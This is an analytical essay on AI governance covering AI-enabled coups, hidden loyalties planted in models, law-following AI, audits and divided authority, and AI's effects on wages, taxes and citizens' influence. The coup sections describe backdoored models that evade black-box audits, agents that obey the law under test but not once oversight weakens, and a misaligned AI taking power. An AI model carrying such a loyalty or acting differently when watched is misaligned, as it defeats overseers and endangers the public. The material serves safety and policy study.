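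Xi used the Shenzhen meeting to urge coordination on safety, while Trump opposed global rules that he said could constrain AI (EconoTimes' *Trump Rejects Global AI Rules as Xi Urges U.S.-China Safety Coordination* (2026)). Trump argues that the United States can't let China take the lead. This is a strong objection to an American pause, and to a fixed ceiling such as MIRI's, which would let China catch up. It is weaker against a speed limit that both countries can verify. If the United States is 7 points ahead on a capability index and both countries gain the 15 points a year that the limit allows, the United States will still be 7 points ahead next year. That would give China less reason to sign, so American negotiators might have to offer something in return, such as access to chips for approved uses.

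Nvidia's co-founder, Jensen Huang, raised a different objection in June 2025. He said he disagreed with almost everything Amodei said about AI, and argued that developers make technology safe by working in the open, where others can examine it. Nvidia profits from selling chips to as many developers as possible, but his argument has some merit, since secret work is the hardest to verify. Openness would let outsiders find more faults, but it would also give every rival the latest methods for making AI improve itself, including rivals that had agreed to no limits.

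## Preventing a small group from seizing control

An agreement between countries can limit how fast each one develops AI, but it does not determine who controls the AI within each country. A president or chief executive could comply with every limit on training and still use obedient AI to take over a government. Alignment alone would not prevent this, because an AI that does exactly what its user intends will also help a user who intends a coup.

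### Why rulers have always needed other people

A would-be dictator needs the army, the police and the civil service, whose staff may refuse to cooperate (O'Keefe, Ramakrishnan et al., 2025, *Law-Following AI*). Workers elsewhere can also resist, which makes a coup less profitable.

Suppose a plot depends on 50 officers, each with an independent 5% chance of refusing and raising the alarm. The chance that all 50 go along is 0.95^50, or about 8%. If the plot instead relies on 50 copies of one AI model with a 5% chance of refusing, and all the copies respond to the order in the same way, the chance that they go along is 95%. But if developers train that model to refuse such orders 99% of the time, the plot nearly always fails. The behaviour of a few widely used models could therefore matter more than the willingness of thousands of officials to refuse.

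Davidson, Finnveden and Hadshar (2025), in *AI-enabled coups*, a Forethought report, describe three dangers.

Leaders could replace their staff with AI that is loyal only to them. This is most dangerous in the armed forces, where drones and robots might obey a single person. Loyal AI in government offices could also help a head of state watch opponents and censor critics. Strikes would achieve little after a coup, and the new ruler could replace even the people who had supported it.

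An AI system could also have a hidden loyalty, seeming to serve everyone while secretly favouring one person or group. An entire AI workforce might come from a few compromised models. If those models did AI research, they could build the same loyalty into their successors until the military used one of them. The report describes the leaders of AI companies as the people most likely to install such a loyalty, especially once AI has replaced the employees who might have noticed it.

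A few people could gain exclusive access to AI that is exceptionally good at designing weapons, planning strategy, persuading people or breaking into computers. An intelligence explosion makes this more likely, because the leading company could pull far ahead and its executives could keep the best model to themselves, perhaps on security grounds. To seize power, they wouldn't need to defeat a whole army, since past coups have succeeded with a few battalions when the plotters could keep other forces from intervening.

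A company could also gain political power without plotting to seize it. *AI Behind Closed Doors* (2025), a paper on the AI that companies use internally, describes how this could happen if governments come to depend on one company's systems for critical strategic work. This is close to the slow loss of influence that can happen without a coup.

People who used AI to seize power might not keep that power. A commenter on *AI-enabled coups* argues that they would have to trust the AI to take over for them, and could not easily use other people to control it at the same time. A misaligned AI could then easily take power for itself.

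### Training AI to refuse

O'Keefe and colleagues use the term "AI henchman" for an agent that serves its principal (the person or body it works for) without regard for the law. They compare it to the "bad man" described by the American judge Oliver Wendell Holmes, who obeys the law only when breaking it would harm him more than it would benefit him. The threat of prison or a lawsuit can deter a human official from breaking the law, but these threats don't deter an AI henchman. Its main reason to obey is to keep its principal out of trouble, which is a weak reason if the principal controls the prosecutors.

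In one example, an American prison warden forges a doctor's note to withhold medicine from a prisoner, whose eyesight is permanently damaged as a result. The prisoner can sue the warden. If an AI warden did the same, the prisoner might have nobody to sue, because the AI is not a legal person, the medical staff acted on a forged note, and the state may be immune.

O'Keefe and colleagues propose law-following AI, which would refuse illegal orders and use only legal means to carry out legal ones. The law would place duties directly on AI agents and bar them from certain government jobs unless they had been shown to follow the law rigorously. In *AI Agents Must Follow the Law*, O'Keefe and Ramakrishnan (2025) want to verify that agents follow the law, even when instructed to break it, before they receive government power. A complete ban on AI agents in government would be simpler, but citizens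 would lose faster and cheaper services.

Earlier proposals of this kind assumed that programmers would have to translate each law into code. Today's models can read the laws, but they still have to interpret them. Suppose a president declares an emergency and orders the arrest of opposition lawmakers, and everyone expects a court full of his allies to approve. An AI that decides what is legal by predicting the court's ruling would carry out the arrests, while one that looks to the purpose of the constitution might refuse.

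O'Keefe, Winter and colleagues (2026), in *Proceedings of the 2025 Workshop on Law-Following AI*, accept that developers would have to make such choices about interpretation and that AI would then apply them automatically on a large scale. Davidson and colleagues want AI to follow the law and also to refuse to help with coups. That refusal could protect against a ruler who rewrites the law before attempting a coup, but somebody would still have to define a coup.

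Refusals can also do harm. The workshop report gives the example of an autonomous weapon that wrongly refuses to attack a lawful target, endangering the allied soldiers who depend on it. Suppose a government's AI agents receive a million orders a year, ten of which are part of a coup. If the agents refuse all ten and wrongly refuse just 0.1% of the rest, they will block about 1,000 lawful orders. During a flood or an epidemic, some of those refusals could lead to deaths. A judge on call could overrule the mistakes quickly, as long as the judge doesn't answer to the person who gave the order.

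Hernandez Delgado (2025) warns in *The Law-Following AI Framework* that an agent might behave lawfully during tests and then break the law once oversight weakens. Verification before deployment would miss this, so agents with government powers would need monitoring for as long as they held those powers.

### Audits, divided authority and shared access

A rule that AI must refuse to help with a coup fails if someone has secretly trained the AI to make an exception. In *Narrow Secret Loyalty Dodges Black-Box Audits*, Lamerton and Roger (2026) planted a secret loyalty in small test models. Audits that relied on the models' responses mostly missed it, but checks of the training data found it.

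To check a model for hidden loyalties, auditors need access to its training data and a way to confirm that this is the data the company really used. They could repeat randomly chosen parts of the training, as inspectors might do under a treaty, and see whether they get the same model. They should also check any older model that wrote some of the data or graded the answers, since it could have passed on a loyalty of its own.

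Because audits can fail, companies should also make hidden loyalties hard to plant. Davidson and his co-authors want security that can stop a company's own senior executives, as well as thieves and foreign spies. They also want research AIs to refuse to insert hidden loyalties or help anyone get around security.

A company could, for example, require two people to approve any training run or any removal of a model's refusals. It could also send a log of each approval to an outside body immediately. The first approver must not be able to dismiss the second. If both report to the chief executive, he can overrule them, and if he also controls the only copy of the logs, he can delete the evidence.

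Sharing access to the strongest models makes it harder for a small group to control them exclusively. If courts, legislatures and rival companies can use models about as capable as the government's, they have a better chance of exposing forged evidence or finding a hidden weakness in a military system. Davidson and his co-authors also want armed forces to buy AI from several suppliers, and no one person to command enough military AI to stage a coup. A single national AI project would make sharing access harder.

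Wider access also gives thieves more places to steal a model from. A company could reduce this risk by letting a court use a model remotely without holding a copy, but the company could then cut the court off or secretly give it a weaker version. The court would need a contract that forbids sudden disconnection and a way to test that it was getting the same model as everyone else.

### How one plot might unfold

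Imagine that the head of the leading AI company makes a deal with a president who expects to lose the next election. The plot unfolds over 11 months:

| What happens | Safeguard that should act | What would show that it had failed |
|---|---|---|
| **January.** The company head obtains a version of the best model that never refuses, supposedly for security tests | A second approver outside his control, and logs held elsewhere | The model is running without a second approval, or the logs have a gap |
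| **March.** He has AI researchers train a successor with a hidden loyalty to the two men | Research AI that refuses, and audits of the training data | Auditors can't reproduce parts of the training from the data they received |
| **June.** The army and the interior ministry adopt the successor | An independent audit before purchase, and several suppliers | Both depend on one model, and auditors could only ask it questions |
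| **October.** The president loses, claims fraud and orders arrests | Law-following AI that refuses, and courts with access to other models | Agents make arrests that a court has forbidden |
| **November.** Officials and workers go on strike | Essential services that still need people | AI keeps the services running without the strikers |

The warnings in January and March appear only inside the company, so the public would depend on evaluators and employees to report them. By October, everyone can see the problem, but few people have the power to stop it.

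If each of the four safeguards from January to October had a 50% chance of stopping the plot, and they worked independently, the plot would get past all of them about 6% of the time. The true risk is higher because some failures cause others. If nobody detects the hidden loyalty in March, the October refusal will probably fail too, since the model was trained to make an exception for the president. A model from another supplier would give the courts separate protection, unless the plotters had also compromised it.

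If the outside body that receives the company's logs reports to the president, who is part of the plot, he can tell it to ignore the warnings. Sending copies of the logs to the legislature and the courts would make the warnings harder to suppress.

### Wood's Oligarch Control Problem

The futurist David Wood argues that the owners of advanced AI are a danger comparable to AI itself. In *The Oligarch Control Problem* (2025), a post on his blog, dw2, he writes that AI could supply more than enough clean energy, healthy food, secure housing and healthcare for everyone, but whether people get any of it would depend on who controlled the AI.

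Wood compares two kinds of singularity:

| | Economic singularity | Technological singularity |
|---|---|---|
| What happens | AI can do almost all jobs better than people | Superintelligence makes all the key decisions |
| What people lose | Economic power | Power to decide their future |
| Who is at risk | Most people | Everyone, including the owners of AI |
| Who holds power | The oligarchs who own AI | Superintelligent AI |
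| What Wood doubts | That the owners would share the abundance | That the AI would care about human flourishing |

Wood calls it naive to trust rival owners to keep each other in check. Each owner might reasonably fear an attack by another, even though there would in principle be enough wealth for all of them and for everyone else. If the next advance in AI could give one owner a brief lead, the others would have a reason to strike first. They would also put their own safety ahead of other people's needs. Wood makes the same argument about rival superintelligences meant to check one another.

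Wood also calls it naive to rely on the owners' morals. Someone who behaved well while gaining power may behave differently once almost nobody can stop them, and an owner whose survival is at stake may drop the company's stated principles. He thinks the incentives would push even decent people to act this way. Similarly, he says, a superintelligence might override moral rules that its designers tried to build in.

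Astral Codex Ten's *It's Still Easier To Imagine The End Of The World* is more hopeful about rivalry. If several AI companies were in a stalemate, or many smaller institutions had capable open models, perhaps nobody could assemble a coalition strong enough to overthrow the government. The government might also control so much AI that a coup would fail.

Wood's argument applies if one owner gets far ahead, and the more hopeful argument applies if the leaders stay close together. Even closely matched leaders might agree to share power among themselves and ignore everyone else. A government strong enough to defeat every coup could also end elections.

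Wood wants people to act early because "Once the singularity arrives, leverage is gone." This is largely true of the leverage people have through their work, since a strike achieves little once AI can do the strikers' jobs. But people would lose that leverage gradually, as AI took over different jobs at different times. Soldiers can refuse orders for as long as an army needs them, even if AI has already replaced most accountants, so a country could protect itself by automating its army last.

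Some leverage could also survive the economic singularity if people set it up beforehand. For example, if chips needed a licence that expires, a court with the power to withhold it could shut down a ruler's AI without needing anyone's labour. This would work only while the ruler could not take over the licensing system or replace the chips. Wood's advice to act early therefore holds, even though his claim is too absolute.

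The industrial revolution is a partial test of whether a ruling group can keep its power through an economic transformation. According to *Capital Ownership Will Not Prevent Human Disempowerment* (2024), the aristocracy controlled the political system when factories and railways needed huge amounts of capital, yet it still lost relative power. Today's AI owners could likewise lose their position, but that wouldn't necessarily help anyone else. The aristocracy lost power to industrialists and, later, to workers whose labour the new factories needed, but after an economic singularity most people would have no comparable source of power.

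The last section of Wood's post, on leverage that people could use now, has a heading but no text. In an earlier post, from August 2025, he proposed a global pause on any new AI that might lead to self-improving general AI, with independent monitors and tamper-proof ways to shut systems down remotely. He put the chance of such a pause at about two-thirds, while one commenter put it at 1%. Under a pause, the current owners of less powerful AI would keep it, so rules about who may command it would still matter.

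### What companies and governments had adopted by late 2026

Companies have gone furthest with written rules for their models. *Claude's Constitution* (Askell, Carlsmith and colleagues, 2026) sets out the values and behaviour that Anthropic intends for its AI, and Anthropic uses it in training. It says Claude should refuse to help concentrate power illegitimately, "even if the request comes from Anthropic itself", and compares this to a soldier refusing to fire on peaceful protesters. *Corporations Constituting Intelligence*, a California Law Review article, calls the constitution the most sophisticated document of its kind that any company has published.

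OpenAI's *Model Spec* (2025) contains what the company calls red-line principles, based on human safety and human rights. According to *Our approach to the Model Spec*, OpenAI has committed never to use system messages (instructions that a developer gives a model before the user's first message) to deliberately compromise the model's objectivity in its own products, such as ChatGPT. This rules out one way to give a model a hidden bias, but a loyalty planted during training would need a different safeguard.

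OpenAI does not train its models to choose which instructions to obey based on the company's view of what is good for society. It says doing so would make the company a judge of morality on a very broad scale. The concern is reasonable, because a model that overrules elected officials based on its developer's judgement also gives the developer power. A narrow rule against helping with coups gives the developer much less power than a general instruction to do good.

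The people such rules are meant to restrain also have a large part in writing them. Anthropic staff led the work on Claude's constitution, with contributions from outsiders and several Claude models. A critic in Lawfare objects that a real constitution limits a ruler's power in order to protect the ruled, and that Anthropic's does not set out to do this.

In *Open Problems With Claude's Constitution*, Mowshowitz argues that it is far too early to make the constitution hard to amend, since it is at best a second draft and will need corrections. But if amendments stay easy, executives could remove the clause that restrains them. A company could keep most of the text easy to change but require public notice and a delay before changing any rule on seizing power.

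Governments have their own reasons to want obedient AI. In its principles for national security partnerships, OpenAI acknowledges that government AI can concentrate state power and says that accountable democratic institutions should decide the limits on government AI. That works as long as those institutions still hold the government to account. But during a coup, the people giving orders may claim to speak for those institutions, and the model or its supplier would have to decide whether to believe them.

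The law offers less specific protection. California's frontier AI act protects certain employees who report catastrophic risks, but it defines a catastrophe by deaths, serious injuries and financial damage, so a bloodless coup could fall outside the definition. The steps companies agreed to under the voluntary White House accord do not include searching for hidden loyalties.

Law-following AI was still mainly a research programme when the workshop report appeared in May 2026. Its supporters had not settled how strictly an AI should obey the law, or what rights it would need if it had legal duties. AI companies already tell their agents to follow the law, but outsiders cannot reliably confirm that an agent would refuse an illegal order from the company's own leaders. Embedded evaluators could test this and inspect the training data for hidden loyalties, but only if the companies gave them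 the full access that the companies have promised.

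## Protecting incomes when AI does most of the work

Even if nobody uses AI to seize power, most people could lose their main source of income, which is wages. Governments rely heavily on taxing those wages, so they could run short of money at the same time as households. The proposed safeguards would give people some other claim on what AI produces.

### Two meanings of "economic singularity"

The writer Calum Chace uses "economic singularity" to mean the end of most paid work, while the economist William Nordhaus uses it to mean economic growth that accelerates without bound. Either could happen without the other. Machines could take most jobs in an economy that grows by 3% a year, and growth could keep accelerating while wages rise.

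*Are We Approaching an Economic Singularity?* (Nordhaus, 2017 draft; published 2021) models an economy that runs on labour and "information capital", such as computers and software. The outcome depends on the elasticity of substitution, which measures how readily firms replace one with the other when their relative prices change. If it stays below 1, labour remains a bottleneck and better computers eventually make little difference. If it is above 1, information capital takes over more of production, including the production of further information capital, and growth accelerates.

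In one simulation, Nordhaus sets the elasticity at 1.25 and makes capital 10% more productive each year. Growth becomes extremely fast after about 70 years. Capital ends up with almost all the income, but by year 80 wages are growing 200% annually, because even a tiny share of such a large economy is worth a great deal.

He then looked for signs of this process in American data. Stanford Digital Economy Lab's *Tracking the economic singularity* updates three of his six tests every month and adds others:

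| Sign of an approaching singularity | Nordhaus's draft | Stanford, July 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Capital easily replaces labour | Ambiguous | Dropped as too hard to measure |
| Productivity growth is rising | Negative | Neutral |
| Capital's share of income is rising | Positive, but about 100 years away | Strong evidence |
| Capital is growing ever faster relative to output | Negative | Dropped, since the ratio might eventually fall |
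| Information capital is a rising share of all capital | Positive, but over 100 years away | Mild to strong evidence |
| Official figures miss rapid productivity growth | Negative | Dropped for now as too hard to measure |

Nordhaus concluded that the singularity was not near. His dates come from extending past trends in a straight line, which he called a primitive exercise. If the trends accelerated, the singularity would arrive sooner. A commenter on *Are we approaching the singularity?*, a forum post about the published article, also objected that the tests use a small amount of fairly short-term data.

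Stanford's version has 12 indicators. In July the lab rated two as strong evidence, four as mild and six as neutral, and found "no decisive evidence of transformation at present". The two strong ratings are weaker evidence than they appear, because the lab compares each indicator with its level in 2010. An indicator that has risen steadily for decades can therefore count as strong evidence without speeding up, and both of these continue old upward trends. Growth in output and in labour productivity showed no break from trend.

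The difficulty of replacing labour with capital today is not much reassurance either. *Data-Driven Automation* (2026) models an economy in which firms collect data as they produce, and the data lets machines do more of the work. Data or capital alone can deliver only finite growth, but together they can produce runaway growth, even if capital and labour start out as complements.

National averages can also hide problems in particular occupations. Erik Brynjolfsson, who directs the Stanford lab, and two colleagues studied American payroll records in 2025. Among workers aged 22 to 25, employment in the occupations most exposed to AI fell by about 13% relative to less exposed ones, while more experienced workers in the same occupations kept their jobs. This decline is a warning about how people start their careers, but it is far from the end of paid work.

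### When wages rise and when they collapse

Suppose AI workers can do everything that human workers do, and both need equipment such as buildings, machines and power stations. A simple production function is:

Y = K^0.4 · (L + M)^0.6

Y is output, K is equipment, L is the number of human workers and M is the number of AI workers. In a competitive market the wage equals the output that one more worker adds:

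w = 0.6 · (K / (L + M))^0.4

Wages therefore depend on how much equipment there is for each worker, human or AI. The table starts with 100 people and 100 units of equipment:

| Case | Output | Wage | People's share of income |
|---|---|---|---|
| No AI workers | 100 | 0.60 | 60% |
| No AI workers, twice the equipment | 132 | 0.79 | 60% |
| 900 AI workers, same equipment | 398 | 0.24 | 6% |
| 900 AI workers, ten times the equipment | 1,000 | 0.60 | 6% |

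When the AI workers arrive, output nearly quadruples and wages fall by 60%. Wages recover if firms build ten times as much equipment, but people receive only 6% of a much larger total. If land or energy limits how much firms can build, wages stay low. Wages also can't stay above the cost of an AI that does the same job, because a firm that can rent one for $2 an hour has no reason to pay a person $20.

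If AI leaves even a few essential jobs that only people can do, however, demand for human labour could soar. *Capital in the 22nd Century*, by Philip Trammell and Dwarkesh Patel (2025), illustrates this with hammers and hands. A third hammer is of little use to someone with two hands, so as hammers become plentiful, hands become more valuable.

Trammell and Patel expect full automation to end this effect. Capital's share of income in rich countries has historically been between 20% and 40%, and they think it would rise towards 100%. Most people own too little to benefit. About a quarter of Americans have no wealth or are in debt, and 42% owned no shares in 2022. The poorer half hold about half their wealth in property, mainly their homes, and an ordinary house doesn't help build robots or data centres. Some of the fastest-growing AI companies are also private, so small savers can't buy their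 shares directly. Trammell and Patel conclude that a global, steeply progressive tax on capital would be essentially the only way to stop inequality from becoming extreme.

The economist Brian Albrecht (2026) argues in *Will AI Prove Piketty Right?* that labour's share of income reaches zero only in a knife-edge case, where either people have no advantage in any task or capital keeps earning enough to attract new savings however much of it there is. Rapid progress makes the second condition harder to meet, because each new generation of chips makes the last one obsolete and investors want compensation for the loss. Capital's share might then settle at 60% or 70%. Zvi Mowshowitz complains in *Dos Capital* that such debates often rest on unstated assumptions.

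Whether labour's share settles at 30% or at zero matters for tax policy, because Albrecht argues that taxing capital hurts workers for as long as the economy needs them. The production function shows how this happens in the economy without AI workers. If the government taxes all capital income at 25% and savers insist on the same return after tax, they will let the stock of equipment shrink by about 38%, and wages will eventually fall by about 17%. Workers lose wages worth 10.5% of the original output, while the tax raises only 8.3%, so they would be worse off even if they received all the revenue.

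This example is close to the worst case because it assumes that savers refuse to accept any lower return. The objection that the tax reduces wages also mostly stops applying once nobody earns them. A heavy capital tax could therefore do harm if it comes early, even if it could become indispensable later.

### Who pays, when payments start and who can stop them

A basic income is a regular payment to every adult, whether or not they work. It needs a source of money, and most of the other proposals are really ways to provide one. The entries in the table are rough summaries:

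| Measure | Who pays | When it starts | Who could stop it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Basic income | Taxpayers or a public fund | On a date set by law | The legislature |
| Tax on consumption or AI services | People who buy them | When the law takes effect | The legislature |
| Tax on capital income | Owners of companies and other assets | When the law takes effect | The legislature, or owners who move their capital |
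| Tax on compute or robots | Owners of the machines | When the law takes effect | The legislature, or owners who move the machines |
| Windfall clause | An AI company that has signed it | When its profits pass a set level | Depends on the contract and the courts |
| Public wealth fund | Taxpayers at first, then the companies it owns | Once the fund has grown | A government that spends or sells it |
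| Shares for every citizen | Whoever supplies the shares | When companies pay dividends | Citizens who sell, or a state that confiscates |
| Job guarantee | Taxpayers | When someone can't find other work | The legislature |

**Taxes on consumption and AI use.** *Public Finance in the Age of AI* (Korinek and Lockwood, 2026) recommends relying mainly on consumption taxes as wages lose importance. A steady tax on spending reaches people who live off their wealth without discouraging saving. Combined with an equal payment to everyone, it also redistributes. If people spend $20 trillion a year, a 15% tax would raise $3 trillion, enough to pay each of 260 million adults about $11,500. Someone who spends $20,000 would pay $3,000 in tax and gain about $8,500 overall, while someone who spends $1 million would pay $150,000 in tax.

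Korinek and Lockwood would also accept taxes on AI output, or "tokens", when consumers buy it. They would exempt businesses, because taxing AI that firms use in production makes the economy less efficient. Dario Amodei suggested in 2025 that AI companies might pay the government about 3% of the revenue from each use of a model. On AI revenue of $200 billion, that would raise $6 billion, or $23 per American adult. Paying each adult $11,500 at the same rate would require AI revenue of $100 trillion.

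**Taxes on capital, compute and robots.** A tax on chips or robots is a tax on particular kinds of capital, and Korinek and Lockwood think it would discourage useful investment as long as people still consume most of what the economy produces. A robot tax could encourage firms to develop technology that helps workers instead of replacing them, but only until labour has lost most of its value.

According to the paper, such taxes would matter more if AI systems came to own most capital and spent most of what they produced on their own projects. Taxes on wages and human consumption would then miss nearly all economic output. Governments would have to "harvest" the AI's capital by taking a share of it each year. In the simplest model, the best yearly rate equals the rate at which people discount the future, about 4%. For example, if AI-held wealth grows from $100 trillion to $120 trillion in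 a year after the AI's own spending, a 4% harvest takes $4.8 trillion and leaves $115.2 trillion to keep growing. With other plausible assumptions, the rate rises to about 11%. The calculation depends on the AI paying its taxes, which is a large assumption about a system that runs most of the economy.

When companies earn more than they need to justify an investment, perhaps because they face little competition, a government could tax the excess heavily without discouraging them from investing. But such profits are hard to tell apart from a fair reward for risk.

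*The Windfall Clause* (O'Keefe, Cihon and colleagues, 2020) proposes that AI companies commit in advance to give away a large part of any enormous profits. In an interview with the Future of Life Institute, O'Keefe defined a windfall as profits above 1% of gross world product, the combined output of all countries. The share a company gives can rise in brackets, like an income tax.

Suppose world output is $120 trillion, and a company promises to pay out 20% of its profits between $1.2 trillion and $12 trillion (1% and 10% of world output) and 50% of any profits above that. With profits of $1 trillion it owes nothing. With $3 trillion it owes $360 billion, or $45 for each of 8 billion people. With $20 trillion it owes about $6.2 trillion, or $770 each.

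Signing costs a company little while such profits seem remote, which makes agreement easier. But the clause binds only companies that sign. It also counts each company's profits separately, so ten companies with profits of $1 trillion each would together earn more than 8% of world output and owe nothing. The Collective Intelligence Project's *Predistribution over Redistribution* objects that the clause starts only after AI has already concentrated wealth to an extreme degree.

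**Public funds and citizens' shares.** A government can instead buy shares in AI companies early and pay people from the returns. Korinek and Lockwood like this as insurance, because the fund earns most if AI takes over the economy and revenue from wage taxes collapses. But paying 260 million adults $11,500 a year would take a fund of about $60 trillion at a 5% return. At a 20% return, which might be possible in an automated economy, $15 trillion would be enough.

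Governments can also easily divert money from public funds. Alaska has paid its residents a yearly dividend from its oil fund since 1982, but in 2016 the governor cut the dividend by about half because the state was short of money. Giving shares directly to citizens, sometimes called universal basic capital, makes it harder for a later government to take them back. However, people can sell their shares, and someone who sells in a world without jobs may never be able to buy more. Trammell and Patel suggest that governments might have to limit how fast people can spend such assets.

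Sam Altman combined several of these ideas in a 2021 essay. He proposed an annual tax of 2.5% on the market value of large companies, payable in shares, and 2.5% on the value of private land, with the proceeds going to all adult citizens. The tax would take half of a 5% return but only an eighth of a 20% return, so it would discourage investment much more today than in a boom when AI-driven growth raises returns.

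**Job guarantees.** The state could also promise a paid job to anyone who wants one. Employing 52 million people, a fifth of American adults, at $30,000 a year would cost $1.6 trillion a year in wages. A basic income of $12,000 a year for every American adult would cost $3.1 trillion. The job guarantee would become more expensive than the basic income at about 104 million jobs, or fewer once supervisors and materials are counted.

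If AI does the work better, many of these jobs would exist only to give people something to do. Korinek and Lockwood cite earlier research which found that tying payments to work makes sense only if work has benefits that people don't consider when deciding whether to do it. Companionship and a sense of purpose might qualify, but a government could support those without requiring anyone to hold a job.

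### What a capital tax would pay each adult

Suppose an economy produces $30 trillion a year and has 260 million adults, roughly like the United States. The government taxes all capital income at 25% and divides the money equally:

| | Capital takes 40% of income | Capital takes 80% of income |
|---|---|---|
| Capital income | $12 trillion | $24 trillion |
| Tax revenue | $3 trillion | $6 trillion |
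| Payment per adult | $11,500 | $23,000 |
| Payment if a third of taxable capital income moves abroad | $7,700 | $15,400 |
| Payment if half of it moves abroad | $5,800 | $11,500 |

When capital's share of income doubles, the tax on it raises enough to double the payment just as people need the money, but the government also collects less from wages. If it taxes wages at 25% too, that revenue falls from $4.5 trillion to $1.5 trillion, and the $3 trillion loss cancels the gain from capital. If the government keeps funding its schools, hospitals and army at the same level, it can still pay only $11,500 per adult. If half the capital income also goes abroad, it can't afford any payment.

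Faster growth would help a great deal. If AI doubled the economy to $60 trillion, capital took 80% of it, and nobody moved their capital, the tax would raise $12 trillion. Wage taxes would bring in $3 trillion, $1.5 trillion less than when capital took 40% of a $30 trillion economy. After the government made up that loss, about $40,400 per adult would remain.

Trammell and Patel expect capital to become much more mobile. Factories now need skilled workers nearby, but robots could work almost anywhere. Investors could shift capital by building new machines elsewhere, without moving existing ones. Suppose an investor starts with equal holdings in two countries and reinvests all profits in the one with lower taxes. At a 5% return, it would take around a decade for the holdings there to be twice those in the other country. At a 100% return, it would take no more than a year.

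Raising the tax rate doesn't solve the problem, because it can drive away enough capital income to reduce revenue. If every percentage point of tax drives away 2% of the original capital income, revenue peaks at a rate of 25%, when half of that income has gone.

Countries could agree on a minimum tax, but each would gain by undercutting the others. A tax haven today stays small because it has few workers. In an automated economy, the country that attracted the most capital might outgrow the rest and become too strong for them to punish. Consumption taxes are less vulnerable to this competition because most people care much more about where they live than where their money is.

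Owners can't move land abroad to avoid a tax, so governments could tax it heavily. But land and other natural resources account for at most about 5% of income today. In the $30 trillion economy, a tax that took all of that income would pay each adult about $5,800.

### What cash trials can show

OpenResearch, a non-profit that Altman helped to fund, ran one of the largest American trials of unconditional cash. Starting in late 2020, it gave 1,000 people on low incomes in Texas and Illinois $1,000 a month for three years, and gave a comparison group of 2,000 people $50 a month. It assigned people to the groups at random, so differences between the groups should come from the money.

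On average, recipients worked one to two fewer hours a week than the comparison group and earned somewhat less. They spent more on necessities such as food and rent, and on helping other people. Their stress fell and their mental health improved in the first year, but those gains had faded by the second.

The trial is good evidence that a payment of this size doesn't make most people stop working in an economy with plenty of jobs, but it is much weaker evidence about an economy without them. Recipients could add wages to the $1,000, and they knew the money would end, which gave them a reason to stay employed. A thousand people are also too few to affect rents or prices, and nobody had to raise taxes to pay them, whereas a national scheme with the same payments would cost $3.1 trillion a year.

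In an economy without jobs, a small drop in working hours would no longer be a concern. People would need to know whether they could live on the payment alone for decades, and whether it would keep arriving. Trials could come closer to testing this by paying everyone in a town for life, but the residents could still get jobs.

### Scarce goods, other countries and the case that jobs will last

Cash payments do not increase the supply of scarce goods. AI might make food and clothes much cheaper, but if every household in a crowded city receives the same payment, they will bid against one another for the same flats. Someone who gets $11,500 and wants to spend 30% of it on better housing may end up paying $3,450 more for the same home. Allowing more homes to be built would help, and a land tax would recover part of the money from landlords, but neither would create more land in desirable places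 such as the seafront.

National schemes also leave out most of the world. AI companies pay most of their taxes in a few countries, and the voters there would probably claim the money first. Poor countries have often caught up by importing machines and know-how that make their cheap labour more productive. Trammell and Patel expect this to slow or stop under full automation, so these countries could lose their main way to grow without receiving anything from an American or Chinese dividend. The windfall clause is one of the few proposals meant to benefit everyone, but in the earlier example a company with $3 trillion in profits would provide only $45 a person.

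Many economists don't expect mass unemployment. Nordhaus describes a model by Daron Acemoglu and Pascual Restrepo in which innovation keeps creating complex new tasks that people do better than machines, while machines take over older tasks. He points out that this process could end if machines became intelligent enough to automate new tasks faster than innovation created them. Even then, some customers may prefer a human nurse, teacher or musician.

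If these economists are right, a large capital tax introduced now would needlessly reduce wages. But waiting also has risks. Matthew Weinzierl's *Discussion of Anton Korinek and Lee Lockwood* (2025) notes that earlier innovations, such as the welfare state and the modern income tax, were responses to major economic changes and sometimes came late.

A government could avoid guessing by writing the trigger into law. For example, it could pay out a quarter of whatever capital earns above 40% of national income. In the $30 trillion economy, the payment would be zero today, $2,900 per adult if capital's share reached 50%, and $11,500 if it reached 80%. The law would need to define capital's share carefully, because the usual figures include rent on housing and some of what the self-employed earn from their work. Young workers in exposed occupations could lose their jobs years before the national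 figure moved, so they would need ordinary unemployment benefits in the meantime.

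## Keeping citizens' influence when governments no longer need their labour

A law that gives people a share of what AI produces protects them only as long as the government obeys it. Today governments have practical reasons to look after their citizens, because they need people to work, pay taxes and serve in the army. If AI removes those needs, people could slowly lose influence over the institutions they depend on, a process called gradual disempowerment. This could happen even if nobody plots a coup and no AI system rebels.

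### How people could lose influence without a takeover

*Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues, 2025) argues that economies, states and cultures serve people fairly well partly because people deliberately steer them, for instance by voting, striking or choosing what to buy. But these systems have also always needed human workers, officials, soldiers and audiences, so they couldn't neglect people too badly without failing. This need is easy to overlook because nobody has ever seen a society without it.

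AI could weaken both kinds of influence. In the United States, consumer spending is about 70% of economic output and pay for labour is about 60%, so the economy consists largely of people making things for other people. If AI does the work, people lose the leverage they had from striking and the wages they spent as consumers. Companies that insist on close human oversight may lose business to companies that don't. People also stop learning skills that AI may soon have, so those skills can disappear before AI has fully replaced them.

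A state that gets most of its revenue from AI companies has less reason to educate its citizens or listen to them, and AI police won't refuse its orders. Politicians might still pass laws but ask AI which laws to pass, how to word them and what existing laws mean. In culture, ideas that ruined a community have tended to die out with it, but AI could keep spreading such ideas however much they harmed people.

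When citizens lose influence in one area, their losses in others get worse. A company that replaces its workers can spend the extra profit on lobbying for weaker rules and on making automation look attractive. Weaker rules then allow more automation, and each step can make sense to the person who takes it. For decades, the tobacco industry used its money in much the same way, to lobby for weaker rules and make smoking look attractive.

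*Memetic Capture* (2026) argues that this process starts in culture, because people's values shape how they govern the economy and the state. It claims that recommendation algorithms have already radicalised politics and shifted elections, but the work it cites for this dates from 2014. Kulveit and colleagues' argument doesn't depend on where the process starts.

Governments might not react in time because slow losses never become urgent. *Policy myopia as a mechanism of gradual disempowerment in Post-AGI governance* (2026) describes a scenario, set around 2049, in which governments keep rushing to help industries that visibly collapse while people's role in the economy shrinks unnoticed. Elections continue in this scenario, but elected representatives approve whatever AI systems recommend.

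### The comparison with oil states

Luke Drago and Rudolf Laine call the underlying incentive problem the "intelligence curse", after the resource curse that afflicts many countries rich in oil or minerals. A ruler funded by oil gains little from good schools or a productive population, and a government funded by taxes from AI companies would be in a similar position.

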